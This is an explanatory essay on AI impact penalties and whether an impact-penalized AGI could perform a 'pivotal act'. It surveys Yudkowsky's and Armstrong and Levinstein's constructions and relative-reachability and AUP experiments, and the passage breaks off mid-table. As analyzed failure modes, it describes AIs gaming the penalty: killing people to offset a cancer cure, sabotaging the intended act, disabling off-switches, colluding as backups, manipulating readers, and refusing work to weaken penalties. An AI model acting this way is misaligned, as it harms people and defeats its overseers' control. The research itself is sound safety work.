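# Low impact versus usefulness: can an impact-penalized AGI still perform a pivotal act?

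## Why does an impact penalty conflict with a pivotal act?

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers its score in proportion to how much the system changes the world. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make capable AI systems do what their operators intend, proposed it to guard against side effects, which are changes that a task did not call for. Some of them also hope to use a very capable AI for a pivotal act, a single job meant to change the world a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described both the penalty and its conflict with pivotal acts in the 2010s, mostly on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

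### Limited orders with large stakes

Yudkowsky had in mind a Task AGI, a general AI that carries out a series of limited orders from people, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie. Its opposite is a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals of its own.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* bases its case for a genie, or Task AGI, on the genie's narrow scope. Before and during a task, a genie can stop to ask its users what they meant. It needs only as much power as the task takes, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Explaining to a machine what "cure cancer" means, including that the patients should survive, is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. Yudkowsky thought the narrower scope might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". However,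 a Task AGI tempts whoever gives it orders for as long as it runs.

Under this arrangement, people work out which short-term task will have benefits lasting centuries, and the AI performs it. The pivotal act is meant to be such a task.

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, that means an action that decisively improves humanity's chances of getting through the arrival of superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky deliberately kept the definition narrow. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify, because somebody could still build a hostile superintelligence the following year.

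Yudkowsky's main example starts with a genie that can build molecular machinery but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. The operators order it to make a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. They use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each researcher gets about 27 years for every day in the outside world. The researchers still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. But they would work much faster than the rest of the world, and Arbital treats that advantage as enough to make the difference between a future that achieves nearly all of its possible value and one that achieves nearly none. Yudkowsky compares the situation to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Raising the share of red aces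 from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal.

People disagree about whether anyone should plan this way. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from one act by one person, institution or AI system. He argues that an institution does harm just by being the sort that prepares for such an act.

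For the plan to work, the AI has to be strong enough to perform the pivotal act and safe enough to switch on. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. As Yudkowsky points out, a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe, but nobody can use it for a pivotal act.

### Big changes instead of bad ones

The standard example of a limited task going wrong is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom fills a cauldron and then floods the workshop. In *AI Alignment*, a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) gave the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and found two faults in this rule. It leaves out nearly everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods or somebody dies. The broom also maximizes its expected score, so pouring another bucket is always worthwhile, because a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron beats a 99.9% chance.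 Nate Soares (2017), then MIRI's director, emphasized the second fault in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, explaining that the goal is bounded but maximizing its expectation makes it open-ended.

In Arbital's *Low impact*, Yudkowsky gives two reasons to distrust repairing the broom with a list of things it must not do. First, nobody can define which changes are bad without saying what people care about, which is complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. Second, the list covers only what its writers imagined, so it will miss the new harms that come with any new ability the AI gains.

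The alternative is low impact, meaning that the AI should disturb fewer things of every kind, whether or not anyone has labeled them important. If ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink, a low-impact AI would prefer ordinary paint to nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. It would not need to know that runaway nanomachines are bad, only that they cause a very large change that the job doesn't require.

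Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* suggests that "big impact" is a simpler concept than "bad impact" and therefore easier to identify. An AI that avoids every big change, or checks each one with its users, would then also avoid the bad ones. Yudkowsky called this a hope. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *Low impact*, doubted that the concept would ever have a clean theoretical specification.

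### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as an equation:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R measures impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which sets how much impact counts against success. Measuring R requires a baseline world to compare with the actual one. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. Most later work uses a similar baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes the field as penalizing departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

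The design puts a ceiling on u but not on R. If u could grow without limit, the AI could always offset more impact with more success, and a paperclip maker would accept any penalty in exchange for enough paperclips. Suppose instead that u runs from 0 to 1. An AI that does nothing scores about 0, and a plan with impact R scores at most 1 − μR. Any plan with an impact above 1/μ therefore scores worse than doing nothing, however well it performs the task.

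The penalty also gives the broom a reason to stop, which it lacked before. Raising the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.0009 points, so the broom stops as soon as the impact penalty for the next bucket would exceed that gain.

Leaving R unbounded is also dangerous. Yudkowsky recalls a penalty that someone once wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An AI with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of near-infinite impact and never completed its task.

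None of this says how to calculate R. Counting the things an action affects does not work, because every action affects everything. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of the Stanford talk, has Yudkowsky observing that his hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ meters per second squared. An AI with a crude picture of the world would seem to behave well under such a count. Once it learned about gravity, every action would carry the same penalty and the penalty would stop influencing its choices. His second attempt adds up distances:

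R = Σᵢ ‖xᵢᵃ − xᵢ^∅‖

Each xᵢ is a variable describing the world, and the penalty compares its value after action a with the value it would have had if the AI had done nothing (∅). This version has problems with chaotic systems such as the weather, where any action eventually moves every molecule of air. But the conflict with pivotal acts would remain even if somebody found a distance that tracked human intuitions about "large" and "small" very well.

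### What the penalty does to a pivotal act

Penalties can reduce usefulness even in ordinary work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies current language-model agents that do favors for one another, where some favors can harm an absent team. When the experimenters penalized harmful favors, the harm rate in these risky cases fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about the downstream effects of earlier actions avoided this loss, cutting the harm rate to 20.7% and raising the share of favors granted to 87%. The agents could find a safer way to do the same favor because the harm was separate from the favor.

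A pivotal act is meant to cause a large change, so its intended effects are much harder to separate from the impact being penalized. Arbital's *Limited AGI* states that if the penalty works, the AI no longer aims to carry out larger-scale plans. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that low impact "seems to preclude any action of significance", and devote one of their paper's main sections to ways around this problem.

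Yudkowsky explains the conflict more fully in the section of *Low impact* headed "Allowed consequences vs. offset actions". An allowed consequence is a further change that follows from the task's success and that the operators do not want prevented, such as people noticing that their cars are pink, or the death rate falling after a cure for cancer. A pivotal act has an enormous allowed consequence. If it works, many galaxies that a hostile AI would have turned into paperclips stay as they are, and that whole difference counts as the AI's impact when measured against a baseline of inaction.

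Yudkowsky lists the bad results in words, but a small equation shows where they come from. Let the task be the upload of the fifty researchers, with u = 1 once they are running. Let G be the size of the difference between rescued and lost galaxies, q the amount by which the upload raises the chance of rescue, and s everything else that the AI disturbs along the way. Then, roughly,

U = 1 − μ(qG + s)

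The penalty may stop distinguishing between plans. If the impact measure has a maximum, qG alone reaches it and s no longer matters, so a tidy upload and one that wrecks a continent receive the same penalty. If the measure has no maximum, s still affects the penalty, but even a slight error in the AI's estimate of qG will outweigh it. And if μqG is greater than 1, the AI prefers to do nothing. The operators could lower μ until the AI goes ahead with the upload, but this also weakens the penalty on every other large change.

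Worse, the AI scores higher by performing the act badly. The task score depends on running researchers, not on rescued galaxies, so lowering q raises U for any positive μ. Of two equally accurate brain-scanning devices, the one more likely to break down after a month gets the higher score. In Yudkowsky's terms, the AI would carry out the pivotal act in whatever way made it least likely to prevent the paperclips. Adding the rescue to u would not help much, because the AI would then have to forecast and try to shape the fate of the galaxies, which a Task AGI was supposed to leave to people.

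The AI could also complete the task and then cancel its benefits to bring the world back to the baseline, which is called offsetting. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is told to cure cancer with minimum impact. It finds the cure and earns the full task score. But the cure lowers the number of deaths per year, which is one of the variables in R, so the AI kills enough people to keep the planet's death statistics where they were. In the Stanford talk, the same idea appears as advice to the machine to "make sure the patient still dies" if it cures cancer.

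The two versions of the story correspond to different ways of measuring impact. If the AI tracks only the total death rate, anyone's death can offset a life saved by the cure. If it tracks individuals, it gets closest to the baseline when the cured patients die of something else at the time the disease would have killed them. A finer measure changes who dies but doesn't remove the incentive. We can't count on the AI to overlook this option, because it is searching as hard as it can for ways to reduce R, and agents in simple simulated worlds have already shown harmless versions of the behavior.

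Offsetting threatens any task with valuable consequences, including curing cancer, which Yudkowsky does not list as a pivotal act. A pivotal act gives the AI more to cancel. After lowering the chance that a hostile AI consumes the galaxies, a low-impact AI could return its measured impact to zero by raising that chance again, for example by building machines that produce hostile AIs at random.

### Exempting the consequences of success

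An obvious patch is to penalize only how the AI carries out the task and exempt everything that follows from the task's success. The AI would then have no reason to kill people to offset the drop in deaths, because that drop would no longer be penalized. The rescued galaxies would be exempt too, which would remove the incentive to sabotage the act.

The patch fails in the pink-car example. Suppose the AI coats the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines. The task succeeds once the last car is pink, and everything the nanomachines do afterward, including consuming the biosphere, follows from the cars having that coating. The patch therefore exempts all of it, as it would any other harm the AI can cause through the completed task. The penalty was meant to prevent runaway nanomachines, but the patched version no longer gives the AI any reason to choose ordinary paint. The AI may even prefer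 the nanomachines if they reach the last few cars more reliably than a spray gun does.

The operators need a rule that allows "people see that their cars are pink" but blocks "the paint goes on replicating". Yudkowsky tentatively suggests asking how typical a consequence is. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, but very few end with the paint consuming the neighborhood. A consequence shared by most ways of doing the task would count as part of the task, and an unusually large one would count as a side effect. The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to specify which consequences are good.

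He raises doubts about it almost at once. "Most" requires a way of counting possible plans, and it is unclear which way would make replicating paint rare. An engineer with a spray gun and an AI with nanotechnology have very different plans available.

His other objection is a counterexample. Suppose operators tell an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant, and they want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity. An AI that aims for typical consequences has no reason to do better than a typical shutdown, so if a typical shutdown leaks a little radioactivity, the AI would accept a small leak. Penalizing only the impact above the typical amount would still permit that leak.

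The same weakness could also work against a pivotal act. If most ways of uploading fifty researchers would end with their research failing, then success would be atypical, and the typicality test would count saving the galaxies as a side effect.

Yudkowsky concludes that a good impact measure should not penalize the results of a cancer cure (including lower hospital incomes and a larger population), car owners gasping at their pink cars, or a Task AGI lowering the odds that a hostile AI consumes the galaxies. It should penalize the radioactive leak and nanomachines that eat a few bystanders. Raw size is a very poor measure by this standard, because the change to the galaxies is acceptable despite being by far the largest, while the leak from one power plant is unacceptable despite being tiny by comparison.

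Arbital leaves open the possibility that some generic measure could sort these cases correctly, and suggests that people might otherwise supply a short list of permitted effects. The cases can be sorted by whether people are all right with the consequences. But "all right" and "bad" are value-laden, and an AI that can tell them apart already has much of the knowledge of human values that low impact was meant to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky writes that designers who rely on this distinction have given up the simplicity that was their reason for working on low impact and "not 'low badness' in the first place".

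## Can a low-impact AI be built to have one large, intended effect?

In the "High impact from low impact" section of their paper (written in 2015, posted in 2017), Armstrong and Levinstein argue that people usually have a much clearer idea of the good they want from a powerful AI than of the harm it might do. They therefore keep the general penalty, U = u − μR, and look for ways to allow one chosen effect despite it. They propose four constructions, none designed specifically for pivotal acts. The upload of fifty researchers is a useful test of each.

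### The world without the AI

All four constructions need a definite picture of the world in which the AI was never switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI start only if a signal gets through a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. They call the signal's arrival X and its failure ¬X ("not X"). The baseline is the AI's forecast of the world given ¬X. They also put the AI in a sealed room, to hide whether it is running rather than to contain it. If people outside could tell, that knowledge alone would make the two worlds different.

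One way to measure distance from this baseline is to choose billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and group futures in which all these facts are the same. R is the largest gap between any group's probability given X and its probability given ¬X.

Because R compares forecasts, effects that the AI cannot predict hardly count. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election because the breakfast included apricots. The breakfast changes the election result without changing the forecast. But a commenter on Armstrong's earlier post *The mathematics of reduced impact help needed* thought that a huge penalty on the state of the world was likely to produce an AI that exerts a lot of power, perhaps by spreading nanotechnology everywhere to keep the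 world on its expected path.

### Lowering the penalty weight

The most obvious approach is to start with the weight μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because nobody knows the right value or how quickly to approach it. The operators might lower μ a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one on the next step. In *Reduced impact AI no back channels*, another earlier post, Armstrong expected most weights to produce either an ordinary maximizer or "a complicated way of doing nothing".

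An illustration with invented numbers shows how narrow the safe range can be. Success scores 1, and its intended effect has size I. A careful plan succeeds with probability 0.7 and has side effects of size 1. A reckless plan succeeds with probability 0.95 and has side effects of size 20. Doing nothing scores 0. The expected scores are:

U(careful) = 0.7 − μ(0.7I + 1)

U(reckless) = 0.95 − μ(0.95I + 20)

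The careful plan beats doing nothing if μ is below 0.7/(0.7I + 1), and it beats the reckless plan if μ is above 0.25/(0.25I + 19).

| Intended effect | The careful plan wins if μ is between |
|---|---|
| I = 100 | 0.0057 and 0.0099 |
| I = 10,000 | 0.00009925 and 0.00009999 |
| Exempt from the penalty | 0.013 and 0.7 |

The top of the range is 74% above the bottom when I = 100, but less than 1% above it when I = 10,000. The range shrinks because both limits approach 1/I as I grows. At a weight near 1/I, a success earns the AI one point but also incurs about one point in penalties, so the AI is nearly indifferent between all its options.

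Operators who cut μ by a tenth at each step would usually jump over the range for I = 10,000, and the first plan they saw the AI carry out would be the reckless one. Even if they set μ within the range, the AI would choose the reckless plan if its estimate of I were 1% too low and do nothing if it were 1% too high. For a pivotal act, I includes the fate of galaxies, which nobody can estimate to within 1%.

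The safe range may not exist, which Armstrong and Levinstein consider the central failure of the method. If an AI visibly does anything, people will report and comment on it, and the news might affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. An AI that foresees this may find that every useful action has a large impact, in which case no value of μ gives a useful action with a small, safe impact.

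Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that operators could also leave the safe range without noticing, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that people do not. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI no back channels* added that gradually lowering the penalty rewards an AI for refusing to work, since each refusal gets the next version a weaker penalty. Armstrong replied that designers could block this kind of bargaining by other means.

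*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tests a more recent method on coding agents and text games. The method raises the weight after observed failures and lowers it after safe actions, so that the long-run failure rate stays near a chosen target. This probably offers little for an act done once, because the guarantee covers an average over many steps, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Practicing on smaller tasks would not show which weight to use either. In the illustration, any weight that is right for I = 100 is more than fifty times too high for I = 10,000, so the AI would never start.

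The last row of the table is much more encouraging because exempting the intended effect makes the top of the safe range about 53 times the bottom, so operators could find the range without much precision. The other three constructions are attempts to exclude the intended effect from R.

### Exempting the message

Suppose the AI acts on the world only by sending a message, O. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the contents of O from the penalty, R, by comparing the future given X and O with the future given ¬X and O. This comparison requires some chance of the same message appearing without the AI, so a separate device produces a random message if the signal fails. Once an observer knows the message, learning that the AI was running should tell them almost nothing more about the future.

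*Reduced impact AI no back channels* applies this to a comet heading for Earth. Governments have built a laser on the moon that could vaporize the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim it. A superintelligent AI, free to move around, sends the coordinates along one wire and then shuts itself down. The AI is not penalized for saving the planet, because the rescue follows from the coordinates. R would be large if the AI also spread copies of itself through the solar system, because that would not follow from the coordinates.

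For the comparison, the AI has to imagine something extremely unlikely, since a random device would type a particular 100-byte message about once in 10²⁴¹ tries. The AI might find it easier to believe that a stray cosmic ray had switched it on after all, so Armstrong specifies that the message in the comparison world came only from the random device. A commenter still worried that the AI would settle on some exotic explanation, such as living in a simulation, and minimize its impact on the wrong world. The commenter suggested very short outputs, down to one bit per question.

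A larger problem is that the message itself is still unsafe. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could aim the laser to leave a smaller comet on course for a city. Armstrong accepted that the channel needs separate controls, calling it "the only unsafe part of the system".

For the upload, the message would be a design for a brain-scanning device. Exempting the design has the same flaw as exempting everything that follows from success, because it also exempts any harm the finished device does. If all the side effects in the illustration come through the message, R is zero for both plans and the reckless one scores higher at every μ, 0.95 to 0.7. The wide safe range in the table requires a rule that exempts only the intended effect. Exempting the message does at least confine the danger to something people can read before they act on it.

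Armstrong later returned to the safety of the message in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017). An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and most designs give it a motive to manipulate its readers. The summary in *Oracle paper* describes two alternatives. One oracle answers as if nobody will read the answer, and the other can transmit only a limited amount of information. A tight limit would suit a short message, such as laser coordinates, much better than a long one, such as the plans for a brain scanner.

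### Comparing the AI with good luck

A coherent message also shows that something intelligent was running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore consider adding a stand-in to the room, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, to answer if the signal fails. A message would then no longer prove that the AI was on. But a low-impact AI would imitate the stand-in perfectly, so its advice would be no better than the stand-in's.

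The AI can give better advice if R compares it only with cases in which the stand-in happened to succeed. Suppose the operators want to get rich on the stock market. They decide to announce that "the AI's advice was good" if their fortune grows tenfold within a year. Call this announcement A. R now compares the future given X and A with the future given ¬X and A, so a world in which the AI made them rich has to resemble one in which they got rich by luck.

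The neatest version uses a thousand stocks. The AI recommends one, or a random draw picks one if the AI is off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, so P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes likely something that could have happened without it.

The proposal uses the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. The AI is not told to bring about the announcement. That instruction would be very dangerous, since an AI could get the words spoken without making anyone rich. The announcement only has to be a reliable sign of success in the world where the AI is off and cannot fake it.

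This construction protects against more than the exempt message does. If the AI hid something harmful in its stock tip, the resulting world would no longer resemble the lucky one, and R would rise. Yudkowsky's typicality test also left open how to count the possible ways of doing a task. The construction offers an answer by treating a consequence as typical if it is common in worlds where the task succeeded without the AI.

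However, those worlds have to be fairly ordinary, so Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A | ¬X), the probability of A without the AI, to be not too low. But people want an AI for a pivotal act because the act is so unlikely without one.

More invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose that fraud or error produces a false announcement one time in a million. In the stock case, real luck is a thousand times more common, so about 99.9% of the worlds with A and no AI contain a real success. Now let A be the announcement that fifty uploaded researchers are running, and suppose the chance that this really happens without the AI is one in a billion. About 99.9% of the worlds with A and no AI then contain a hoax or a mistake. A low-impact AI has to stay close to those worlds, so R is large if the upload is real and small if it is fake.

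The construction could still help with a pivotal act that people had a reasonable chance of performing by themselves. For example, they might have a thousand designs for a brain scanner and know that one works, but not which one. The construction could help them choose the right design, as it could help them choose the right stock, but it couldn't help them invent a scanner that nobody was close to building.

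### Two AIs and one asteroid

The fourth construction, which does not rely on luck, involves an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that can deflect it if someone supplies an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is a large impact. So Armstrong and Levinstein have two AIs, Alice and Bob, find one coordinate each.

Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds, she wants to output the correct x-coordinate and otherwise have a low impact. With Bob off, nobody supplies the y-coordinate and the laser misses, so outputting the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing, and she does it. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. This works without deceiving Alice, since she can be almost certain that Bob is on and still be indifferent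 to what happens in that case.

Designers could divide other tasks the same way, even delivering a message that has no natural halves. Alice could scramble the message with a key that both AIs can compute and people cannot, while Bob outputs only the key. Either output alone would be noise. In principle, two AIs could use this method to deliver the plans for a brain scanner, and neither would count the rescued galaxies as its own impact.

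But the penalty would then do almost nothing to make the plans safe. It applies to Alice only in worlds where Bob is off, and in those worlds her output is noise, whether it encodes a good scanner or a dangerous one. Safety would depend on the designers' definition of a correct answer, which is easy to write for a coordinate but very hard to write for a machine that scans brains.

Even the coordinate may not be simple. When Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, shared the paper online, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy commented that anyone with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid could give the problem to a safe mathematical oracle and would not need Alice and Bob. Without such a model, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and the "correct" coordinate might affect the world through some unintended mechanism. Another reader replied that the asteroid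 only illustrated how two uncoordinated AIs could behave and was not a plan for deflecting asteroids. That is fair, but Kosoy's objection applies to a pivotal act because it would be a real plan.

The method also fails if the AIs can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine Alice and Bob as robots that walk over to the laser and aim it by hand. Each has to act as if the other is off while watching it move. The robots would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and nobody could predict what they would do next. This matters for the upload because Yudkowsky's genie would have to work in the physical world to build molecular machinery.

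Alice could send a robot in her place, but this creates another loophole. She might build one that outputs the x-coordinate if Bob is off and does something completely different if Bob is on, since her penalty covers only the first case. Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme version, in which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. Alice's standard would still count this as low impact. They would like to exclude such artificial either-or rules, but found no easy way to tell them from natural ones. Philosophers have the same difficulty with Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterward.

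In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to close the loophole by requiring the AI to write the robot's goals in terms of events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. Correct aiming cuts the chance of an asteroid strike only by a factor of about 10, so the robot can still do its job. A reader objected that a hundredfold increase in the chance of nuclear war is hardly safe. Armstrong then suggested lowering the limit to a factor of 2 and conditioning on an announcement that the asteroid had missed. This makes a specific exception for the deflection, which is the kind of exception the two-AI method was supposed to make unnecessary.

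### When each AI is the other's excuse

Alice and Bob have a large effect together because the laser needs them both. Two AIs can also have a large effect that neither counts if they share a task and each would do the whole job if the other did nothing. Each compares the world with one in which it did nothing, finds almost no difference, and concludes that it has almost no impact. Arbital calls this the problem of the backup AGI and credits Armstrong with noticing it first.

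An AI could create this situation itself. During one task, it builds a backup to help with the work, which looks harmless because the two together take the same steps the AI would have taken alone. On the next task, each can count its own impact as low because the other would act anyway. Designers could require the AI to consider how the backup will affect later tasks, but an AI that minimizes its impact across tasks might steer its programmers toward giving it less impactful work.

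The operators can be the backup too. If the signal in the wire fails, they will probably try again, so the AI soon runs even in the world that was meant to lack it. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this in a footnote and expect that other techniques could stop the AI from taking later attempts into account. If those techniques failed, a pivotal act would be an especially bad case, because operators who believe humanity's future depends on the act will almost certainly retry. The AI's measured impact would then be close to zero, even counting any harm it did along the way.

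Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI in a group indifferent to whether the others exist. Each would then judge itself as if it had no backup, so the whole task would count as its own impact. But the same assumption lets Alice and Bob fire the laser. If every AI ignores the others, none of them will count harm that takes several AIs to cause. Armstrong and Levinstein call the proposal a patch for one issue, and say that a proof that no further issues remain would be very useful.

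## Do relative reachability and attainable utility preservation leave room for a pivotal act?

Armstrong and Levinstein measured impact by comparing facts about the world, such as air pressure and stock prices. From 2018, other researchers compared the AI's options instead. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become for the AI to reach each possible state of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much the AI's prospects of achieving other goals have changed.

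### Paying for broken eggs

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with two tasks. In one, an agent has to walk from A to B, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Breaking the vase or the eggs is irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken to complete the task. A strict ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it.

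They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. The penalty applies to breaking the eggs even though that effect is intended. The agent breaks them anyway because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. It spares the vase because the shortcut would save only a few steps, which is not enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

For an agent to perform a pivotal act, the reward would have to exceed the penalty on everything the act changes. Raising the reward that far has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight μ, so this approach has the same narrow range of safe weights.

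### Three baselines

The penalty also depends on the baseline. The starting state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Using it penalizes the agent for every later change, including changes other people make, so the agent has a reason to interfere with what they do.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything, much like Armstrong and Levinstein's world in which the AI never started. This baseline causes offsetting, where the agent undoes its own effects to reduce its penalty. An agent that rescues a vase keeps incurring a penalty, because the vase is broken in the baseline, until it breaks the vase itself.

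The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each change counts once, when the agent makes it. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, the method simulates the future with and without that action, keeping the agent idle afterward in both cases.

The stepwise baseline removes one of the worst incentives in a pivotal act. An AI that has prevented a hostile AGI would not reduce its penalty by building another one later, because that would count as a new change. But Naiff and Goel point out that some offsetting is useful, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Under this baseline, an AI that built a factory to make brain scanners would have no reason to dismantle it afterward.

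Inaction can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, an AI halfway through a dangerous procedure could do a lot of damage without penalty if doing nothing would have caused the same damage.

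### Lost options and gained options

The simplest option-based measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability fixes this by averaging over all n possible states:

RR = (1/n) Σₓ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline, and reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It equals 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, it shrinks with each step needed to reach x. The "max" means the standard form penalizes only lost options.

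Turner (2018), in *Towards a new impact measure*, replaced states with goals. Painting cars pink has a low impact on this view, because the painter can still do many other things afterward, while filling the universe with pink cars leaves little else to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, then tested the idea on simple agents. With m auxiliary goals, which the agent tracks but does not pursue, and leaving aside a scaling factor, the score for taking action a in state s is:

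U(s, a) = u(s, a) − (μ/m) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The absolute value bars make gains count as much as losses. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to disable its off-switch, because that improves its prospects on almost every goal. Counting gains also penalizes changes nobody minds, such as the agent becoming better at what its designers really want.

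### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in small grid worlds, using agents that learned a separate value for each state and action, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. In Vase, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route wedges the box in a corner.

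| World | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase | Succeeds | Usually puts the vase back on the belt | Succeeds |
| Box | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

One version of relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. It ignored reversible changes, so moving the vase added no penalty for the agent to cancel.

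An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so those worlds mostly test whether a penalty creates new problems. It scored 0 in Box, which is also the closest of the three to the omelette because the agent can't finish without an irreversible push. With either measure as the penalty, the agent chose the push that closed off fewer states.

For each penalty in each world, the experimenters tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best score on the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. The results therefore show that a good weight existed, but they don't show that anyone could have found it without such a score. The weight for a pivotal act couldn't be chosen this way, because nobody could try the act eight times and keep the best result.

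Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds, each with a reward of 1 for completing the task and a hidden penalty of 2 for causing a side effect. The side effects were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. With 30 randomly generated goals and μ = 0.67, AUP passed all five tests. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to design choices and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains.

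The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch, because it compared single steps and so missed most of the delayed effect. For a pivotal act, an agent would have to make this comparison much further ahead, in a far less predictable world.

The same experiments include a small version of the pivotal act's problem. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so finishing the task left the agent unable to achieve anything else. With the scaling that Turner and colleagues used, the final score was 1 − μ, and the agent never finished when μ was above 1.

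*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a larger test in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. SafeLife has billions of possible states. Agents earned rewards for building gray patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers measured damage to green patterns. AUP needed only one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network trained on random exploration. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

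| Task | Side effects with AUP | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for ordinary side effects. AUP lowered the task reward in only one of the four tasks, and it seems to have helped the agent learn in two. But the agent became more cautious as the researchers raised the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The green patterns, like the vase, were also separate from the job, so the SafeLife results provide little evidence about tasks whose goal is itself a large change.

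### A pivotal act with ten possible states

To see how both measures treat a pivotal act, suppose there are ten equally weighted states, all within the AI's reach, and four of them contain a hostile AGI. A state counts as 1 if the AI can reach it and 0 if it can't, and AUP has one auxiliary goal for each state. In the last two rows, three of the six states without a hostile AGI are initially out of reach, and the act makes them reachable.

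| The act | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Closes off the four hostile states for good | 0.4 | 0.4 |
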